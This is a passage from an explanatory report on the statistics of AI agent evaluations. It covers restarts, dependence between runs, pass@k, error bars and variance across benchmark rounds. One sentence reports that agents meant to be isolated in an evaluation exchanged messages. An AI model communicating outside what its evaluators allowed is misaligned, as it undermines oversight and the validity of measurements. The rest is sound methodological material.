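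A more serious problem is that weaker runs tended to end early. Of the 52 runs, 35 ended before their planned length, and in 77% of these cases the run's best score was below the median of the runs that continued. The long runs that remain are therefore better than average, but the simulation treats them as typical. As a result, the estimated chance of having reached a target falls at some run lengths, which is impossible for a single agent because a target once reached stays reached.

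Siboni and colleagues ran one real campaign of 15 fresh runs with a unit of 5, or 160 iterations in all. Its best program scored 51.6. They compared this with 20,000 simulated campaigns, in which each run's best score came from a recorded run of the same length. The simulated campaigns had a median score of 51.9, and half of them scored between 46.7 and 52.3. The real campaign was at the 39th percentile, and they call it typical.

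One campaign can rule out only a very large error in the simulation. Even if the simulation were so optimistic that three out of four real campaigns fell below its median, a result at the 39th percentile would be unsurprising. Five real campaigns that all fell below the median would be fairly good evidence of a problem, because that would happen only 3% of the time if the simulation were correct. One campaign took 4.1 hours, so five would take less than a day.

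The simulation also had to use results from 30-iteration runs for the campaign's one 40-iteration run, because no recorded run was longer than 30 iterations. Since it only redraws recorded scores, no simulated campaign can beat the best recorded score, 55.5, though a real campaign could. In 22% of the simulated campaigns, the best score was exactly 55.5.

Siboni and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 17 runs that reached their planned length, and the real campaign fell to the 24th percentile. They argue that performance could not have affected when these runs stopped. But many of the runs that someone stopped early were poor, so leaving them out may make the simulation more optimistic instead of correcting it.

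The comparison also concerns the best score after 160 iterations, not the number of iterations needed to reach a target. The real campaign scored about 50 within its first 70 iterations, while the simulated average for reaching that target is 111 iterations. These figures are compatible because waiting times that average 111 iterations would often be 70 or less.

These problems affect the study's main practical finding less. With 40 iterations in total, fresh single-iteration runs reached an expected best score of 36.4, compared with 45.4 for the best split into longer runs. The difference between one run of 20 iterations and two runs of 10 was too small to measure.

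### Predicted and real restarts of a coding agent

*Executable Prefix Values* tests restarts more thoroughly, with 240 real ones. The researchers first took 47 failed runs of the Qwen3.6-27B agent, all from tasks that it solved in two to six of its eight original runs. They reconstructed the state of the files at various steps and let the agent continue from each many times, to estimate its chance of still succeeding. To estimate the chance of success from a fresh start, they used the share of the eight original runs that had succeeded within the number of steps remaining in the 100-step budget. They set the restart point at the first step where a fresh start looked at least 10 percentage points better than continuing.

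The calculated increase in success from 44% to 57% depends on this rule. Such a step existed in 30 of the 47 failed runs, and the researchers restarted the agent eight times for each. The real restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 45% predicted from the original runs and an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. The researchers attribute the shortfall from the prediction to selection, because the rule tends to choose cases in which the fresh start looked better than it was.

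The results for individual runs show this effect clearly. In 13 of the 30 cases, the chosen restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Continuing from step 0 is the same as starting afresh, so any difference between the two estimates must come from chance. The following table averages the published results separately for these cases.

| Restart point | Cases | Predicted success | Real success | Estimated success if continued |
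|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 45% | 26% | 27% |
| Later | 17 | 45% | 49% | 25% |
| All | 30 | 45% | 39% | 26% |

For restarts at step 0, the predicted gain disappeared. One task from the Django software project appears three times in this group. The agent had solved it in two of its eight original runs, but all 24 new runs failed. For later restarts, the prediction was about right, and a fresh start did much better than continuing. The size of that gain is still uncertain. The 30 cases come from only 14 tasks, and the rule favours steps where the estimated chance of success from continuing happened to be low.

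The researchers measured the chance of success step by step only for failed runs, so they had to assume that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded. A real monitoring system would sometimes raise false alarms. When they instead calculated the effect of restarting wherever a language model marked the agent's first mistake, success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. Two of the four models marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

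The rule is also impractical, since measuring one failed run took 331 continuations on average. The 57% is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of what a very well-informed restart rule could achieve. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B agent, the calculated gain was only 5 points, because a fresh start helps less when an agent solves few tasks.

### Which records are good enough?

Simulated restarts need several runs on every task, and more if the evaluator wants to include rarer successes. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, 9 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the same chance takes about 30 runs. The evaluator should simulate each task separately and then average the curves, using a flat line at zero for each task with no success. For the 150 software tasks, the average would level off at 81% because 28 tasks had no success in eight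 runs each, and the report should state this.

The runs should end the way they would in use, either because the agent stops by itself or because the user will apply the same cap.

A sample of real restarts can test the remaining assumptions. The evaluator picks tasks at random, restarts the agent after each failure until it succeeds or reaches a total budget, and compares the results with the simulated curve. The tasks should be random because picking those on which restarts look most promising would repeat the selection effect in *Executable Prefix Values*. In the ten-run example, the simulated success rate is 62% within a total of 10 million tokens. One hundred independent sequences of real restarts would measure the actual rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points and use at most a billion tokens.

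With only one run per task, an evaluator can still report the success curve up to the cap and the total cost per solved task, but can't predict whether a second attempt at a failed task would succeed.

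## How does dependence between runs change the results and their error bars?

The usual formulas for repeated attempts, simulated restarts and standard errors assume that runs are independent. Runs can be dependent because they are on the same task, they share some condition, or information passes from one to another.

Runs on the same task share its difficulty, so a failure on a randomly chosen task makes another failure on it more likely. For a single task with a known success rate, one failure does not change the probability of another.

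A shared condition can be a prompt, a cache, a server fault, the model version the provider is serving that day, or the computer the runs use. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a vendor's summary of experiments by Anthropic, reports that success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the largest and the smallest of six allocations of computing resources. Moderate extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while generous ones let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. Microsoft (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same evaluation on their own machines and get different scores. More runs don't average out such an effect if they all use the same machine.

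Information passes between runs when an agent keeps a memory, sees earlier solutions or exchanges messages with other agents. Evaluators can't assume that runs are isolated, since METR (2026) reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated in one evaluation had exchanged messages.

### Two attempts on the same server

Suppose a server is equally likely to be in a good state, in which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, or a bad one, in which it succeeds 20% of the time. A single attempt succeeds 50% of the time. If the state stays the same for two attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 0.96 in the good state and 0.36 in the bad one, which averages to 0.66. If the attempts were independent, this probability would be 0.75. Both attempts succeed with probability 0.64 in the good state and 0.04 in the bad one, so pass^2 is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for independent attempts.

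| Attempts (k) | pass@k, shared state | pass@k, independent | pass^k, shared state | pass^k, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Dependence also increases the average number of attempts a user needs to get a first success. The average is 1.25 in the good state and 5 in the bad one, or 3.1 overall, compared with 2 if the attempts were independent.

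Which column applies depends on how the user will retry. A user who retries immediately will probably find the server in the same state and should expect 0.66, while one who waits until the state has had time to change can expect 0.75. An evaluator who makes each run on a different day may therefore report a higher success rate than a user who retries immediately would get.

### Finding dependence in the records

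*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper that models agent runs as Markov chains (random moves between a fixed set of states), proves that the example follows a general rule. Let p be the chance of success under a shared condition, and suppose that the attempts are independent once the condition is known. Averaging over the possible conditions gives

pass^k = average of p^k ≥ (average of p)^k

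pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − average of p)^k

When k is 2 or more, a shared condition that affects p therefore raises pass^k and lowers pass@k, compared with independent attempts that have the same average success rate. If the condition doesn't affect p, both stay the same.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row 42% of the time (0.75³). This is correct if the trials are independent. If they share a condition, the chance of passing all three can range from 42% to 75%, reaching 75% when the condition alone decides whether all three succeed or fail.

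The paper proposes testing for dependence by subtracting the kth power of the average success rate from the measured pass^k. For k = 2, this difference is the variance of p, which is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 in the server example.

Unequal task difficulty also raises pass^2 above the square of the average success rate, even if no run affects another and the servers work perfectly. If one task has a success rate of 90% and another 10%, the average pass^2 is 41%, while the square of their average success rate is 25%. In the debugging experiment by Magnuson and colleagues, the command-line agent with Nemotron had a success rate of 56.7%, whose square is 32%, but a pass^2 of 50.7%. Differences between the 500 tasks could account for the entire gap of 19 points. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists task difficulty among the possible shared conditions, along with prompt templates and cache states, so a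 large gap indicates that some condition varies but doesn't identify which one. The paper checks the inequalities only in simulations, which can't show how large the effect of servers or caches is in practice.

Calculating the difference separately for each task doesn't solve the problem, because the number of successes alone contains no information about dependence. With n runs on one task and an observed success rate of p, the usual estimate of pass^2 always differs from p² by −p(1 − p)/(n − 1), whether or not the runs are dependent. For the ten runs in the example, the difference is 0.222 − 0.250 = −0.028.

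The evaluator also needs to know which runs shared a condition. Suppose runs A to E took place on Monday and runs F to J on Tuesday, so all five successes fell on Monday. Both runs succeeded in 10 of the 20 pairs from the same day and in none of the 25 pairs from different days. If the day made no difference, all five successes would fall on one day only 0.8% of the time, so the evaluator should find out what changed between the two days. A split of four successes and one would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 21% of the time.

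### Attempts that differ on purpose

Dependence can also raise pass@k. Suppose a task has two plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the agent picks one at random. Two independent attempts include at least one success 75% of the time. If the software makes the agent use the other approach on its second attempt, one of the two always succeeds. Each attempt still succeeds 50% of the time, but pass^2 falls from 25% to zero.

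For two attempts with the same success rate p, the general formula is

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − p)² − covariance

The covariance is positive if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. For the shared server it is 0.09, which lowers the probability that at least one attempt succeeds from 0.75, the value for independent attempts, to 0.66. For the two approaches it is −0.25, which raises that probability from 0.75 to 1.

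Real attempts rarely complement each other so perfectly, and making them different can make them worse. When Magnuson and colleagues paired a command-line run with a debugger run, the pair solved fewer problems than two command-line runs. But the mixed pair did a little better than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because the tasks that are hard for one agent are not always hard for the other. With Nemotron, two command-line runs solved 62.7% and two debugger runs 55.9%, an average of 59.3%, while the mixed pair solved 60.3%. With GPT-OSS, the average was 56.3% and the mixed pair solved 60.0%.

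But the debugger agent was much weaker on its own. It solved 49.6% of the problems in a single run with Nemotron and 40.3% with GPT-OSS, compared with 56.7% for the command-line agent with either model. Replacing a command-line run with a debugger run therefore lost more solutions than the added variety gained.

### Runs that see earlier solutions

In the steel-rolling study, Siboni and colleagues also tried passing solutions from one run to the next. They compared the campaign of 15 independent runs with a seeded campaign, in which the prompt for later runs included the three best programs found so far. The model could improve these programs or ignore them. Both campaigns followed the same schedule and took 4.1 hours each.

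| Campaign | Median of the 15 runs' best scores | Best score in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Unseeded | 34.4 | 51.6 |
| Seeded | 43.2 | 48.3 |

The typical run was better with seeding, but the best run was worse. One would expect this if earlier solutions help an average run but also lead the model to explore fewer new ideas. In the unseeded campaign, one run scored 50.0 with its first working program. A run that starts from existing programs may be less likely to make such a lucky find.

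With one campaign of each kind, however, the difference in best scores is very weak evidence. Half of the simulated unseeded campaigns had a best score between 46.7 and 52.3, so 48.3 would be an ordinary best score without seeding. The difference of almost 9 points between the medians is more suggestive. But a good program found early in the seeded campaign could have raised the scores of all the later runs, so its 15 runs are closer to one observation than to 15. Ten campaigns of each kind would take 82 hours and allow a proper comparison.

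Seeding also invalidates the usual calculations. Siboni and colleagues estimate the best score of several runs by multiplying the chances that each run stays below a given score, which is correct only for independent runs. If each of 15 independent runs has a 10% chance of reaching a target, at least one reaches it 79% of the time. If the runs are dependent, that chance can be as low as 10%, when they all succeed or fail together, or as high as 100%, when every campaign contains at least one success. Simulated restarts might also draw a late seeded run as the start of a new campaign, before the programs it built on exist.

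### How much do repeated runs add?

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on each of 20 tasks to estimate how often it succeeds on tasks of that kind. These 100 runs provide less information than single runs on 100 different tasks. The difference depends on the intraclass correlation r, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. If r is 0, runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and if r is 1, they always have the same outcome, so repeating a run adds no information.

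With m tasks and n runs on each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

m × n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 20 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 3, or about 33. The next table gives the standard error of the success rate for several designs, assuming a true rate of 50% and the same correlation.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error (points) |
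|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |

Treating the 100 runs on 20 tasks as independent would give a standard error of 5 points instead of 8.7. No number of runs on these tasks could give more precision than 40 independent runs, because the sample would still contain only 20 tasks.

The correlation between runs on the same task can exceed 0.5. It can be estimated by dividing the variance of the success rate between tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. For the command-line agent, the results of Magnuson and colleagues give about 0.76 with Nemotron and 0.67 with GPT-OSS. Their 1,500 runs per model, three on each of 500 problems, therefore gave about as much information as 600 independent runs.

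The formula also applies to runs that share a condition. In the server example, the correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If an evaluator makes ten runs on one task while the server stays in the same state, they estimate the success rate only as precisely as 2.4 independent runs would. The standard error is 33 points, compared with 16 if the state varied independently from run to run. It falls to 13 points if the evaluator makes five runs in each state, because chance no longer affects the mix of good and bad states.

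The evaluator can't detect this dependence from the ten results alone. In the good state, they would typically see eight successes and calculate a success rate of 80% with a standard error of 13 points, although the long-run rate is 50%. When comparing two agents, it helps to alternate their runs on the same machines so that a good or bad day affects both.

### These tasks or tasks like them?

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish an agent's success rate on a particular benchmark from its success rate on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. The variance of the estimate for the wider population has two parts:

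variance = (variance between tasks) / m + (average variance within a task) / (m × n)

More runs per task reduce only the variance from differences between runs of the same task, while more tasks also reduce the variance from differences in task difficulty. When estimating the success rate on the benchmark itself, task difficulty adds no variance because the tasks are fixed.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The overall success rate was 48%.

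| Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| For the wider population of tasks | 7.3 |
| For these 20 tasks only | 2.0 |
| Treating all 400 runs as independent | 2.5 |

The last figure is wrong for both questions. For the population, it is about a third of the right value, because the calculation treats the 400 runs as if they were on 400 different tasks. For the 20 fixed tasks, it is somewhat too large, because the calculation treats the differences between tasks as chance.

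The tasks count as fixed if the claim is only about them, such as how many of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures an agent can prove, or how many of a company's 20 specific monthly reports it can automate. A claim that an agent fixes 60% of software bugs also covers bugs outside the benchmark, so its error bar has to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Even then, the formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population. Benchmark authors often choose tasks deliberately, and neither more runs nor a wider error bar corrects for an unrepresentative choice.

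For summaries such as pass@k, expected cost or a whole success curve, evaluators can calculate the error bar by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20 in the benchmark, putting each one back before the next draw. Whenever a task comes up, take all five of its runs.
2. Recalculate the summary from the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

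Keeping a task's runs together preserves the dependence between them. Drawing individual runs from the pool of 100 would ignore that dependence and make the error bar too narrow again. If some tasks are related, such as bugs from the same software project, the evaluator should draw whole groups of related tasks.

If the tasks are treated as fixed, the evaluator keeps all 20 and resamples only the runs within each task. This works poorly with few runs per task. With two runs per task, the resampled variance averages half the true variance, and a task that the agent solved in every run, or in none, appears to have no uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that their own formulas have the same weakness when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

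Even for a single task, the groups of runs used to estimate pass@k overlap, so treating them as independent understates the standard error. The ten runs in the example form 45 pairs, and 78% of these contain a success. If the true success rate is 50%, the true pass@2 is 75%, and its estimate would have a standard error of 6 points if the pairs were independent. Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula that accounts for the runs that pairs share, and it gives 16 points.

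When two agents work on the same tasks, dependence can narrow the error bar on the difference between their success rates. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training on a benchmark of business tasks. On 104 booking tasks, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two results came from different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points, and the 9.3-point rise would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. But tasks that were hard before training usually stayed hard afterwards. Comparing the two versions task by task removes most of the effect of this shared difficulty and reduces the standard error of the difference to 1.1 points.

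### Ten rounds of the same benchmark

Many published scores come from a single run on each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

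The best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance if each agent was run for only one round.

Chance in individual runs is enough to explain a spread of this size. The model DeepSWE-preview with the agent program R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task and all runs were independent, the standard deviation between rounds would be 2.1 percentage points. The measured value was 1.5 points. We would expect a lower value when tasks differ in difficulty, because tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add no variation between rounds.

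The spread between rounds doesn't reflect conditions that all ten rounds share. If every round ran on the same undersized computer, all ten scores would be too low, but their standard deviation could still be small. The 6-point gap that ZenML reports between resource allocations is larger than any standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely token, didn't remove the variation. DeepSWE-preview with the agent program nano-agent still scored between 18.2% and 21.4%. Small numerical differences, for instance from how a server groups requests, can change one token and so alter the rest of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. The same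 agent also scored lower at temperature zero, averaging 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many rounds an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 rounds per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 rounds. With the smallest and largest standard deviations they observed, detecting a 1-point improvement would take 8 and 51 rounds, respectively.

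These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Thirty-six rounds can be enough to show that one agent is one percentage point better on those tasks, but its advantage on other software problems could be larger, smaller or negative. An evaluator who cares about new problems would usually learn more by using part of that budget on additional tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite a proposal by Mustahsan and colleagues (2025) to report the intraclass correlation as a measure of an evaluation's stability. A high correlation means that the agent tends to get the same result each time it does a task. This is good for users, but repeated runs then add little information for an evaluator who wants to generalise to other tasks.

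### Error bars for a whole curve

The points on one success curve come from the same runs. In the ten-run example, the three runs that succeeded within 2 million tokens also count as successes at 5 and 10 million. If run B succeeded by luck, the curve is too high from 2 million tokens onwards. For true success rates of 30% at 2 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, the correlation between the two estimates is 0.65.

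Because the success rates at the two budgets come from the same ten runs, the difference between them is more certain than their separate error bars suggest. The rate rises from 30% at 2 million tokens to 50% at 10 million because two of the ten runs succeeded between those budgets. The standard error of this rise is 13 points. It would be 21 points if the two rates came from separate sets of ten runs.

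A *pointwise interval* describes the uncertainty at one budget. If all ten runs are independent, the 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 19% to 81% for five. If an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals at 2 million tokens would contain the true rate at that budget, and the same is true at 10 million. But the intervals can be correct at every budget in fewer than 95% of the experiments, because each budget adds another chance that an interval misses the true rate.

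A *simultaneous band* contains the entire true curve in at least 95% of experiments. For n independent runs on one task, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that extends the same distance above and below the measured curve at every budget:

distance = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n))

This is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.14 for a hundred. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 740 runs.

| Budget (million tokens) | Measured rate | Pointwise 95% interval | 95% band for the whole curve |
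|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 7% to 65% | 0% to 73% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 0% to 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 7% to 93% |

A pointwise interval is enough if the evaluator chose the budget before seeing the results. If the evaluator picks the budget where an agent seems strongest after seeing the curve, the pointwise interval at that budget is too optimistic, and the evaluator needs a simultaneous confidence band. Claims that one agent is better than another at every budget, or that their curves cross, also require a band.

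The formula for the band doesn't apply to a curve averaged over tasks with several runs each, because those runs are not independent draws from one distribution. The evaluator can instead produce an approximate band by resampling whole tasks and recording the largest vertical distance between each new curve and the original. The band then extends above and below the original curve by the distance that 95% of the resamples stay within.

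### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Small samples also limit the conclusions that can be drawn from some prominent results. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, in April 2026 and 6 in 10 in May. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval is 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May.

Chance could explain the apparent doubling of the success rate within a month. If the true rate had been the same both times, a difference of at least three successes would still occur 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall. The results are also compatible with a much larger improvement, so the overlapping intervals don't prove that nothing changed. AISI would need about 40 attempts each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

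If the grading was correct, any one of the three successes in ten attempts rules out a success rate of zero, however wide the error bars are. That conclusion is firmer than any the comparison supports. Even the lower end of the April interval matters if an attacker can try again. A success rate of 7% per attempt gives a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, though the chance would be lower if the attempts shared an obstacle.

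The intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on this cyber range. They don't account for a server problem or a change in the agent's software that affected all ten attempts in one month. They are also calculated for one fixed network, so they don't show how often the agents would succeed against a different one.
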